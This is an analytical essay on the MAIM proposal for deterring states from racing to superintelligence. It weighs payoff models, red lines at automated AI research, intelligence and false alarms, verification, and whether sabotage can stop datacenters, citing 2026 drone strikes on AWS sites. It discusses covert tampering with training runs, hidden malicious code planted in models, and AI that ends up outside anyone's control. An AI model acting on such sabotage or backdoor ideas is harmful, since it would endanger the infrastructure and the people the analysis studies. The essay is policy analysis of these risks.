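In the first case, Rehman and colleagues are nearly right. A state would race even if it thought that rivals had a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If a sabotaged state ended up exactly as well off as one that had held back, only certain failure would remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advances in algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, so an attack on a datacenter would not undo them. A state that raced and lost its datacenter might still have better algorithms than if it had held back. That could leave it better off overall, in which case the threat of sabotage alone could not deter it.

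In the second case, the threat works if the state sees sabotage as at least slightly more likely than not. The harm might come from the destruction of datacenters that also serve the wider economy, or from a war that followed. Hendrycks and colleagues need this result, but it is hard to get from preemption alone. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer the nuclear comparison by setting retaliation aside, but without further punishment the state moves back toward the first case, where the threat works only if the state sees sabotage as almost certain.

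The third case deters nearly as well as the second without making sabotage more painful. If both sides share the benefits of AI, a state that holds back has something to lose by racing. Critics have built some of their alternatives to MAIM on this idea, and Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a path to cooperation. The fourth case combines the second and third, so even the threat of sabotage that would probably fail could deter a state.

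The payoff from restraint also depends on what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They first gave the lone racer 4, but lowered this because they doubt that a lead in AI would bring decisive power. With a payoff of 3, a state gains nothing by racing alone, so even a small risk of sabotage would deter it. With a payoff of 4, the risk would have to exceed 25 percent, assuming a state gets 0 if rivals sabotage its project.

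But a state that expects its rival to race gets 0 by holding back and 1 by joining in. If it thinks the rival might gain a monopoly, restraint could look much worse than a failed project. With W at 100, M at −5 and R at −50, the formula gives a threshold above 100 percent, so no threat of sabotage would deter the state. MAIM therefore has to be mutual in practice, because a government will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same or believes it can stop the rival itself.

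The probability in the model is the chance that the entire bid fails, which may take more than one attack. If a state can make three independent attempts and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all three is only about 51 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, rivals would need a more than 98 percent chance of stopping each attempt. A state that can rebuild quickly is therefore harder to deter than one that would lose its only datacenter.

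### Would rivals carry out the threat?

The racing state also has to believe that its rivals would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that other threats might deter the saboteur. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now.

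To support MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as evidence that vague threats can deter. They point out that generals have spoken of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without specifying exactly which attacks would qualify, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. If they are right, the same threat might discourage China from attacking the power supply of an American datacenter.

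The forms of sabotage most likely to stop a large project are also the most likely to bring retaliation, so it is harder for rivals to threaten them believably. Tampering with a training run is a more believable threat, but it would do the victim less harm.

A government might still accept the risk of war if it felt sufficiently threatened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were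 evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja have more confidence in national security officials. They argue that spying on rival AI projects and preparing cyberattacks against them are routine work for intelligence agencies and military hackers, even when the stakes are low. This makes preparation likely, but a political leader would still have to order an attack and accept the consequences.

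The two sides also disagree about how an attack would look to the victim. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the long run, but the victim's response will depend on what its leaders and public think at the time. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people currently see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable.

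Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to put numbers on the argument. He treats the United States as the racing state and China as the saboteur, and gives his personal estimates for three steps:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
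- If that happened, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM dynamics will slow AI by six months or more. The first two steps give a 42 percent chance of effective sabotage. In the illustrative model, an American government that accepted that figure would race in every case except the fourth, where sabotage brings severe harm and restraint brings benefits. The comparison is rough, and it favors MAIM in one respect, because it treats a six-month delay as equivalent to the failure of the whole project, which is a much larger setback.

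Delaney also explains why the United States might be more willing to back down than this comparison suggests. Avoiding a nuclear war matters more to the American public than gaining decisive power over China, and a compromise could preserve most of what the country wants. China could make backing down easier by slowing its own AI development. If it sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, the United States would be more likely to escalate. But American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it didn't act on.

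If governments do take the threat of sabotage seriously, it may never need to be carried out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the threat alone could lead states to police their own AI developers. For this to remain stable, each side would need to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. Even if deterrence worked, states could still accidentally build AI with dangerous goals.

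### What if a state races anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state willing to race whatever the consequences. Sabotage could slow the state down, and the threat of sabotage would force it to divert money and effort from research to protection. If it hardened its project, refused inspections and continued despite milder attacks, its rivals would also have clear evidence of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

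This is a good argument for having the means of sabotage, but it counts delay as success, and a threat that only slows a determined state has not deterred it. Delay is valuable if governments use the time well, for instance to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it could also give researchers time to find better ways of aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. They are unsure whether safety would improve overall, because rival states might also train their AIs to seek power over one another.

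Lowering the payoff from racing can also help to deter a state. In the first case of the model, suppose that protecting the project lowers the state's payoff by 20, whether or not the project succeeds. W falls from 100 to 80 and M from −5 to −25, so the chance of maiming needed to deter the state falls from about 95 percent to 76 percent. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. If it reduced the actual chance of maiming from 97 percent to 70 percent, a state that would have held back would race instead. Whether protection helps or hurts deterrence depends on which effect is larger.

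Hardening may also be poor evidence of a state's intentions. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain from a first strike. A government that followed this advice for defensive reasons would look much like one preparing a bid for monopoly. Refusing inspections and continuing a suspected intelligence recursion would be stronger evidence, though a government might refuse inspections to protect military or commercial secrets.

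Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response. In the model, this implies that M is very low, because later steps on the escalation ladder would threaten far more than the AI project. The claim is plausible for missile strikes and wider hostilities, but less so for a few failed training runs, which a government could accept in order to win.

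### Why covert sabotage sends no warning

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early sabotage can serve as a warning when other communication has failed. A rival would begin with a mild attack to show that the racing state had crossed a line and that worse could follow. But if the developer mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary bug, it fixes the problem and tries again, delayed but with no more reason to expect sabotage than before.

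Repeated failures might eventually make a developer suspect sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 10 percent chance that a rival is tampering with all its training runs. It knows that 30 percent of ordinary runs fail and believes that 90 percent of sabotaged runs would. One failure should raise its estimate to 25 percent, a second to 50 percent and a third to 75 percent. Since a large run can take months, the developer might need most of a year to become fairly confident that it was being sabotaged. A careful saboteur could delay detection further by attacking less often, but that would also do less damage.

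If sabotage is meant to persuade a particular government to change course, that government also needs some idea of who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but it cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker or judge how far that attacker would escalate. MAIM does not need attribution when the aim is only to break a project.

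A saboteur could make its warning believable by privately admitting the attack and describing details that only the attacker would know. Keeping the admission private would spare the victim's leaders some public pressure to retaliate. But the details would help the victim's engineers find and close the route the attacker used, so the saboteur might lose one of its best methods.

Delaney also suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. American officials might then hesitate to trust the resulting models with military work, even if the models performed well in tests. In the illustrative model, such doubts would reduce W, the value of winning the race. If they halved W to 50 and restraint was worth 40, the chance of maiming needed to deter the state would fall from about 57 percent to 18 percent. If restraint was worth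 nothing, it would fall only from about 95 percent to 91 percent.

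## What would trigger sabotage, and could rivals see it in time?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that states should try hardest to deter intelligence recursion. In a post on X after the paper came out, Hendrycks described the red line as a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expected a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the post and argues that this line is unclear, hard to monitor and too close to the danger.

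The line is drawn at an activity, recursion, rather than at a level of ability. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that threatening to sabotage "AGI" would achieve little, because the term is too vague to shape a rival's expectations. They single out recursion because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI, a gap that hardly justifies a war. But if American AIs began a recursion at ten times the ordinary pace and Chinese AIs followed six months later, the United States would by then be about five years ahead, measured in ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a recursion could end with nobody in control of the AI, so even the racing state's allies would have reason to object.

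### Could a state stay just short of the line?

Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and they must be able to communicate clearly where it lies.

The first condition is difficult because a laboratory can automate its research gradually. Strategists call this salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Abecassis expects that AI's help to researchers will grow smoothly, and Delaney calls self-improvement a "quite fuzzy and continuous" threshold. He adds that a state could gradually expand its training runs and stock of chips.

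A simple calculation shows how much a laboratory could gain without crossing the line. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the research 100 times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If each piece of work has to wait for the one before it, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/100).

| Share of research done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
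| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The calculation ignores time spent waiting for experiments, so real gains would be smaller. Even so, "fully autonomous" has a weakness as a threshold. A laboratory whose staff still did 5 percent of the work would not have begun a recursion as the paper defines it, but by this calculation it would be moving 17 times as fast as before, well beyond the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. A government could keep a few people in the process and truthfully deny that it had crossed the threshold.

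By the same figures, AI could take over half of the research before the pace doubled, so a rival that could measure AI's share would get a long warning. But the last few percentage points increase the pace most, and from outside, a laboratory at 90 percent would look much like one at 99 percent.

Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. He borrows "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to turn a civilian program into a bomb. An AI company might let its systems write software autonomously, which most governments would accept, and then direct the same systems to AI research or to designing a weapon. Rivals who waited until then to act would have almost no margin for error.

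An earlier line would leave more time, but more ordinary products would cross it. Abecassis points out that a company can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a better programming model will usually be better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. They can also make a finished model more capable with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A rival that drew the line at a model able to run a recursion would therefore have to judge what the model might later be able to do.

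Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line drawn at recursion might be too close to superintelligence. They argue that the inspections MAIM encourages would then help states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. This plan is reasonable once inspections exist, but until then states would have to rely on a line that a careful rival could approach very closely without crossing.

### What laboratories report about themselves

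AI companies have begun to say how much of their own work they have automated. Anthropic, for example, says its AI model Claude writes most of the company's code. People can still choose the experiments and interpret the results when AI does the programming, so a company that has automated most of its coding is not necessarily close to full automation.

Suppose AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code but directed only 20 percent of its research projects. A foreign analyst would think a recursion was near if they counted code, but a long way off if they looked at who directed the research. Neither number would fit neatly into the table above, because a person who supervises AI may still set the pace of the work. A red line based on recursion would require both sides to agree on what to count.

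In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement gave rival governments public dates to plan around, but it defined the goals in terms of human jobs, without specifying how much of the work people would still do.

Neither company claims to have crossed the paper's threshold, but outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them. A company has a reason to exaggerate its automation if it wants investors and to play it down if it fears foreign sabotage, and a rival government would have to guess which reason was stronger.

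### Does the line need to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. They recommend precise red lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks, which they describe as different ways to shape what a rival expects. They note that laws often forbid "unreasonable" conduct without listing every case, and that people still adjust their behavior. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such vague terms, unusually fragile.

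Ambiguity is a sensible answer to salami slicing. A state that knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it, so keeping the line unclear makes the state leave a margin. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No NATO country has said exactly what would make it fire on a Russian jet, but Russian pilots would probably take more risks if they knew that none ever would.

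Rivals can see less under MAIM than the two sides can in these examples. NATO's radar operators and the Russian pilot both know where the jet is, even if they disagree about what it may do there. Abecassis explains deterrence using American policy on Taiwan, which leaves open how Washington would respond to a Chinese invasion, but nobody would doubt that an invasion had begun. Under MAIM, both the event and the response are uncertain. A judge can hear the evidence and settle what a word like "reasonable" means, but a state that suspects a recursion has to judge the case itself, perhaps within weeks.

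Vagueness also causes problems for the state making the threat. If its leaders have not decided what would justify sabotage, their intelligence agencies do not know what to look for, and an official who wants to attack can always find some development that seems to qualify. A government could avoid this by setting a fairly exact threshold in private and describing it loosely in public. Its analysts would then know what to look for, and the rival, not knowing exactly where the threshold was, would still have to stay safely below it.

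Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to narrow the uncertainty as AI develops. Negotiators might agree that AI may propose and run experiments as long as people approve each new training run. This rule would be clearer than "fully autonomous", but a laboratory could satisfy it by having an employee approve every run without scrutiny.

### Days, months or years?

How much warning rivals get depends on how fast a recursion would run. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that it could happen within days to weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. The main text of *Refining MAIM* is more cautious. It gives no timescale and reports only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could happen too fast for rivals to detect and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that "most projections" put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, but they do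 not name any.

Other writers disagree just as widely. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Delaney, reviewing the debate in December 2025, thought months to years more likely. He thought a sudden jump was possible but would be surprising, because AI had been improving fairly steadily. Mazarr, who expects an even slower transition, points out that scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries and factories would have to build what it designed.

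These judgments concern something no laboratory has yet reported doing. Steady progress so far is evidence against a sudden jump soon, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI replaced human researchers, because that would change the process that produced the trend. Mazarr's point about factories applies mainly to the military use of superintelligence, since an AI could become far more capable inside a datacenter before anyone had built anything with it.

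Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence requires ten doublings of an AI's research ability, and that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. All ten would take about six months if the first took three months, but only about four weeks if the first took two weeks. The total is about twice the length of the first doubling, so the dispute is largely about how quickly a recursion would get going. The first doubling could take months if every gain requires a new large training run, but it could be much shorter if AIs can find most of the gains by improving software and testing it on small models.

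The assumption that each step is faster than the last also matters. If improvements became harder to find and each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, a recursion that began with a three-month doubling would take about six and a half years.

In the six-month version, the first five doublings take almost the whole time, and the last five, which could fairly be called the decisive part, take less than six days. A rival that needed two months to notice the project, a month to decide and a month to prepare an attack would strike when the project had completed just one of its ten doublings. In the four-week version, the same rival would strike about three months after the last doubling.

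Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that a recursion lasting months could leave time for sabotage, but only if governments act while the results still look modest. If leaders wait for proof of an intelligence explosion, they might not get it until the explosion's last few days.

### What can outsiders see?

A government can learn a good deal about a rival's AI industry without access to its computers. Satellites can photograph datacenters under construction, along with their cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show whether a site gives off heat. Trade records and informants in the supply chain help analysts estimate how many chips a country has, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how heavily those chips are used. This evidence is useful because the largest AI projects still need enormous buildings.

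None of it shows what the chips are computing, and a recursion would be especially hard to pick out. Much of the work would be running existing models to write code and plan experiments, which from outside looks like running them for paying customers. If each of the 10,000 AI researchers in the paper's illustration needed ten chips, and each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, together they would use 150 megawatts. A company already using a gigawatt to serve its customers could fit them into its existing buildings. Their experiments would need more power, but any large laboratory also uses power for experiments.

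A rival would need access to code or people to tell the difference. It could learn from records of chip activity whether AIs were launching experiments without human approval, and from an employee whether researchers still made the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues include the professional activities of a rival's scientists in what is worth watching.

Arnold argues that the paper relies too much on computing power, chips and datacenters as signs of progress. He wants intelligence agencies to pay equal attention to new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, as well as to talent and energy. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

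DeepSeek is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but it does not show that a country could hide a recursion. R1 caught up with existing models but did not surpass them, and DeepSeek published it for anyone to download. A cheaper method also helps whoever has the most chips, since a large laboratory can copy it and use it at a larger scale. Chip counts may therefore remain a fair guide to who could win a race, even if they reveal little about the timing.

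The number of laboratories makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have been careless about security and foreign spies can operate more freely in an open society. Chinese companies often publish their models, which helps American analysts, but their close ties to the government make them harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China might see enough to hold back from attacking a harmless American project, while the United States, knowing less about Chinese projects, could be quicker to assume they are dangerous.

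Better security would also reduce what China can see. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the steps that would suit someone who wants MAIM to work, partly because rival states could then see more. Few companies would welcome this, because a spy who can read a laboratory's code to check for a recursion can also steal the code. Arnold expects such theft to increase tension even when the spy's government only wants reassurance.

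The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their AI work. Arnold expects them to tighten secrecy and perhaps spread false reports that understate their progress, which advanced AI could make more convincing. A policy of sabotage relies on states being able to monitor their rivals' progress, but it could make that monitoring harder.

A rival with good spies might still misjudge the threat. Delaney observes that forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on its development. He notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that the current approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders might therefore receive accurate reports of an American recursion and not believe it could succeed.

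### False alarms

Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI work. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of it only after China had pulled far ahead.

False alarms would be common even with fairly good intelligence, because most AI projects are harmless. Suppose a government assesses 1,000 suspected projects, of which 5 percent are real bids for monopoly. Its intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of the real bids and wrongly flag 10 percent of the innocent projects. They would raise 40 correct alarms (80 percent of 50) and 95 false ones (10 percent of 950). About 70 percent of the alarms would be false, even though the agencies judged nearly 90 percent of the projects correctly.

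The table compares this with two ways to reduce the number of mistakes.

| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Real projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source of intelligence | 40 | 95 | 70% | 10 |
| Two independent sources that must agree | 32 | About 10 | 23% | 18 |
| One source, with false alarms cut to 1% of innocent projects | 40 | About 10 | 19% | 10 |

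Waiting for a second source removes most of the false alarms, but the government then misses 18 of the 50 real projects instead of 10. The benefit also depends on the sources being independent. If China really were stockpiling chips for a cloud service, satellite analysts and customs investigators might make the same mistake for the same reason.

A government could face repeated false alarms even if it monitored only a few projects. If it reviewed a dozen harmless laboratories every three months, it would make 48 judgments a year. With a 10 percent error rate, it could expect about five of them to be false alarms.

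Whether leaders would attack on such weak evidence depends on how they weigh the harm from an attack against the harm from a rival's success. Suppose that an attack always works and does the attacker the same harm whether or not the suspicion is correct. If 30 percent of alarms are correct, attacking makes sense on average when a successful rival would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the attack. A cautious leader might consider war with a nuclear power so harmful that no alarm could justify an attack. But a leader who expected permanent subjugation could order one while knowing that the alarm was probably false.

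Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned about premature attacks because of this danger. They predicted that each side would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that misperception would become much more likely. Arnold adds that a government that thinks its rival is about to attack may decide to strike first, and that the rival can reason the same way. This can happen even if neither government is building superintelligence, as long as each believes the other suspects it of doing so.

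Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early but, as with other worries about instability, they argue that any race to superintelligence would bring the same danger. They even suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

That reply accounts for the fear but not for how governments would act on it. A state that has prepared cyberattacks and trained people to carry them out can respond to a false alarm much faster than one that has yet to start planning. Milder options also make a mistaken attack less damaging, so leaders may be more willing to risk one. MAIM could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks, though each would be less destructive than the preventive war it is meant to replace. Whether that is an improvement depends on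 how often a small attack would escalate into a large one.

### What could verification add?

Verification would help most by clearing innocent projects. In the last row of the table, when the false-alarm rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, the share of alarms that are false drops from 70 to 19 percent. To achieve this, inspectors would only need to show convincingly that most datacenters were doing what their owners claimed, even if they found no more of the real projects.

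Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of datacenters as possible methods. Location verification can rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a coded message to a chip, which answers using a secret key that no other chip has. If the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal can travel farther and back in that time. Several trusted computers in different places can narrow down the position. A dishonest owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer.

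This would help governments find smuggled chips or a concealed datacenter, but it would not show whether chips in a known building were being used to serve customers or to design the next AI. To detect a recursion, an inspector would need trustworthy records of what the chips were running and who had ordered it. AI-assisted inspection is supposed to provide that information without exposing the code, but it is the less developed idea. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the work on verification since the paper appeared as "early yet promising".

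Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help in the "far future", when AI development may need fewer or less centralized computers. Arnold objects to building a deterrence regime on tools that do not exist yet, and worries that a state could pass the critical thresholds before they are ready. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States and China trust each other so little that they might struggle to confirm even a slowdown both wanted.

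Getting a rival to accept inspectors is a separate problem. Abecassis considers it circular to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, because a state can only threaten to respond to a recursion if it can detect one, and it needs inspections to detect one. The state could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in. He considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

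Spying gives states some information to begin with, so the problem is not completely circular. They could start with a threat based on suspicion and use it to obtain modest measures, such as location checks on chips, before asking to see what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this sort of progression when they say that deterrence can begin with each state's own capabilities and develop into international verification. They also argue that governments will not hurry to build verification tools without a strong reason, and that deterrence would provide one. Until inspections begin, though, states would be basing their threats on the kind of evidence that produces the most false alarms.

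## Can sabotage stop a large AI project?

Even if a government detects a bid for AI monopoly in time and is willing to attack, the attack still has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to, because they think no state could protect such a large project quickly enough. They have a good case that sabotage could interrupt the project, but ending it is much harder because its most valuable parts are easy to copy.

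### Why burying a datacenter is difficult

A datacenter could be protected from missiles by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise spending to several hundred billion dollars. The datacenter would also be difficult to cool and to expand, since each new hall would require more digging. Building underground would not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

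A buried datacenter would still need some cooling equipment on the surface, where a missile could reach it. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. A one-gigawatt datacenter that removed all its heat by evaporating water would need about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Other systems use less water but need large banks of fans. But an attacker who destroyed only the surface equipment would leave the chips, the most expensive part of the datacenter, intact. Burial would therefore make an attack less destructive even if it could not keep the datacenter running.

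The estimate of the building time is more open to question. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall thinks an underground datacenter would take more than three years to build, compared with 1.5 to 3 years above ground, and would cost about twice as much per square foot. Three to five times the above-ground building time would be 4.5 to 15 years. Hall's figures are weak evidence about a gigawatt site, because he has a financial interest in selling bunkers and most of his clients want something smaller than an average datacenter. His figures suggest that the concrete shell would be a minor expense. He estimates that an underground shell the size of a Manhattan block would cost perhaps $200 million, before power, cooling and servers.

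Several hundred billion dollars is also easier to raise than it once was. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A superpower could find the money, but it could not make up the lost time. If a surface datacenter took two years to build and a buried one took six, a rival building on the surface could install several generations of chips before the bunker opened. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that protecting a project in the near term would greatly reduce its competitiveness.

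War has made some governments and companies consider paying that cost. The United Arab Emirates is urgently revising its plans for a huge AI datacenter because of the threat of Iranian strikes, and Rochefort (2026), in *Guerre en Iran*, reports that such sites now have to be designed like military bases. Russia's state-owned telecommunications company, Rostelecom, has talked with a mining company about moving some datacenters underground, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). Camouflage is a cheaper option, described by Cawley (2026) in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*. These are plans, and nobody has yet shown that a buried datacenter could train the largest models.

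Smaller underground datacenters look more practical. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* describes a plan by two American companies to bury ready-made datacenter modules for military use. Armada's largest module draws 10 megawatts, so matching a one-gigawatt datacenter would take 100 of them. But 15 could house the 150 megawatts of chips that 10,000 AI researchers might need. A state might therefore train a model in a vulnerable datacenter on the surface, then move copies into bunkers to continue the research. The researchers' experiments would need computing power beyond those 150 megawatts, and the modules would still have to release their heat.

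### Leaving projects open on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve this vulnerability, so they recommend security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. Terrorists who stole a model able to design a virus might use it at once, whereas a rival superpower has cities and an economy to lose and may be close to building a similar model anyway. A superpower that could no longer disrupt the project would lose its main reason to stay calm about it.

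In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending the paper suggested that states might agree to keep their chips in large datacenters even if AI development came to need fewer chips or could be spread across many sites. The reader also suggested that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries without breaking anything.

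Protection against theft often hinders sabotage too, but some measures work only against theft. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than 11 days to copy the model, which gives the developer time to notice. A saboteur might need to send in only a few kilobytes of code, so the limit would hardly matter.

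In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including limits of this kind. It aimed the controls at criminals and most other attackers, and said that the most sophisticated state attackers were outside their scope. This is close to what MAIM requires, although Anthropic was describing what its controls covered rather than trying to reassure Beijing.

This middle level of security may not last. It works only if terrorists are much worse at hacking than superpowers, and AI could narrow that gap by giving a small group skills that once required an intelligence agency. A developer would then need the strongest available defenses just to keep terrorists out, and those defenses would keep out rival governments too.

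### Attack and defense in 2026

The growth of datacenters helps both attackers and defenders. Very large sites help the attacker because they are easy to find and hard to replace. The planned Emirati complex, for example, would draw five gigawatts, and OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But having many large sites helps the defender. If a country has 30 and an attack has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of disabling all 30 would be only about 4 percent.

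A government seeking a monopoly could also order other companies to hand over their chips. The attacker might then have to disable most of the country's large datacenters, including those that were not part of the project when the crisis began.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Losing one building then no longer means losing all the chips. But the sites have to exchange results as they train, which makes the links between them new targets. Delaney suggests that China might covertly hire criminals in the United States to cut fiber-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid. Spreading out also protects less against hackers than against missiles, because sites that run the same software may share the same flaws.

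Backups give the defender its clearest advantage. Developers regularly save a copy of a model's weights during training so that they don't have to start again if a machine breaks. Developers who save a copy every hour and store it elsewhere would lose at most an hour of training, plus the time needed to find other chips, if a missile destroyed the datacenter.

Covert sabotage can get around this protection. If a hacker corrupts a training run and nobody notices for six weeks, every backup from those six weeks may contain the damage. The developer then has to work out when the tampering began and return to a backup from before that date. Covert sabotage could therefore destroy more training progress than a missile strike, even though it leaves the chips intact.

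Better laboratory security also favors the defender, but Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" in September 2025. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Stronger protection would make quiet tampering harder, and a state that lost this option might have to choose between attacking openly and doing nothing.

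AI that finds software flaws could help a saboteur find a way in, but it could also help a developer search its own code before anyone else sees it. In August 2025 the US research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43. A saboteur has better prospects with cooling and power equipment, because operators often leave old software running on it for years rather than risk an outage.

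The balance will probably shift toward the defender as a project nears superintelligence. A state that is far ahead in AI will probably have the best automated hackers and defenders. Cyberattacks would then become less reliable just when rivals most wanted to use them. Wildeford and Delaney note that large advances in AI-enabled attack or defense could change this picture.

### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

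On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was responding to American and Israeli strikes on its territory. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies datacenter reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

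Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so a region should keep working if an accident disables one zone. The design did not allow for a coordinated attack on several zones, and the drones knocked out two of the three in the Emirates at once. They damaged buildings and cut power, and in some places water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

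Repairs took far longer than the usual cloud outage:

- Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again. AWS did not confirm whether its buildings had suffered direct damage, as Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported.
- On 30 April, neither region could support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that several more months of disruption lay ahead.
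- Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site. Iranian state media claimed that they had destroyed it.
- On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for restoring service.

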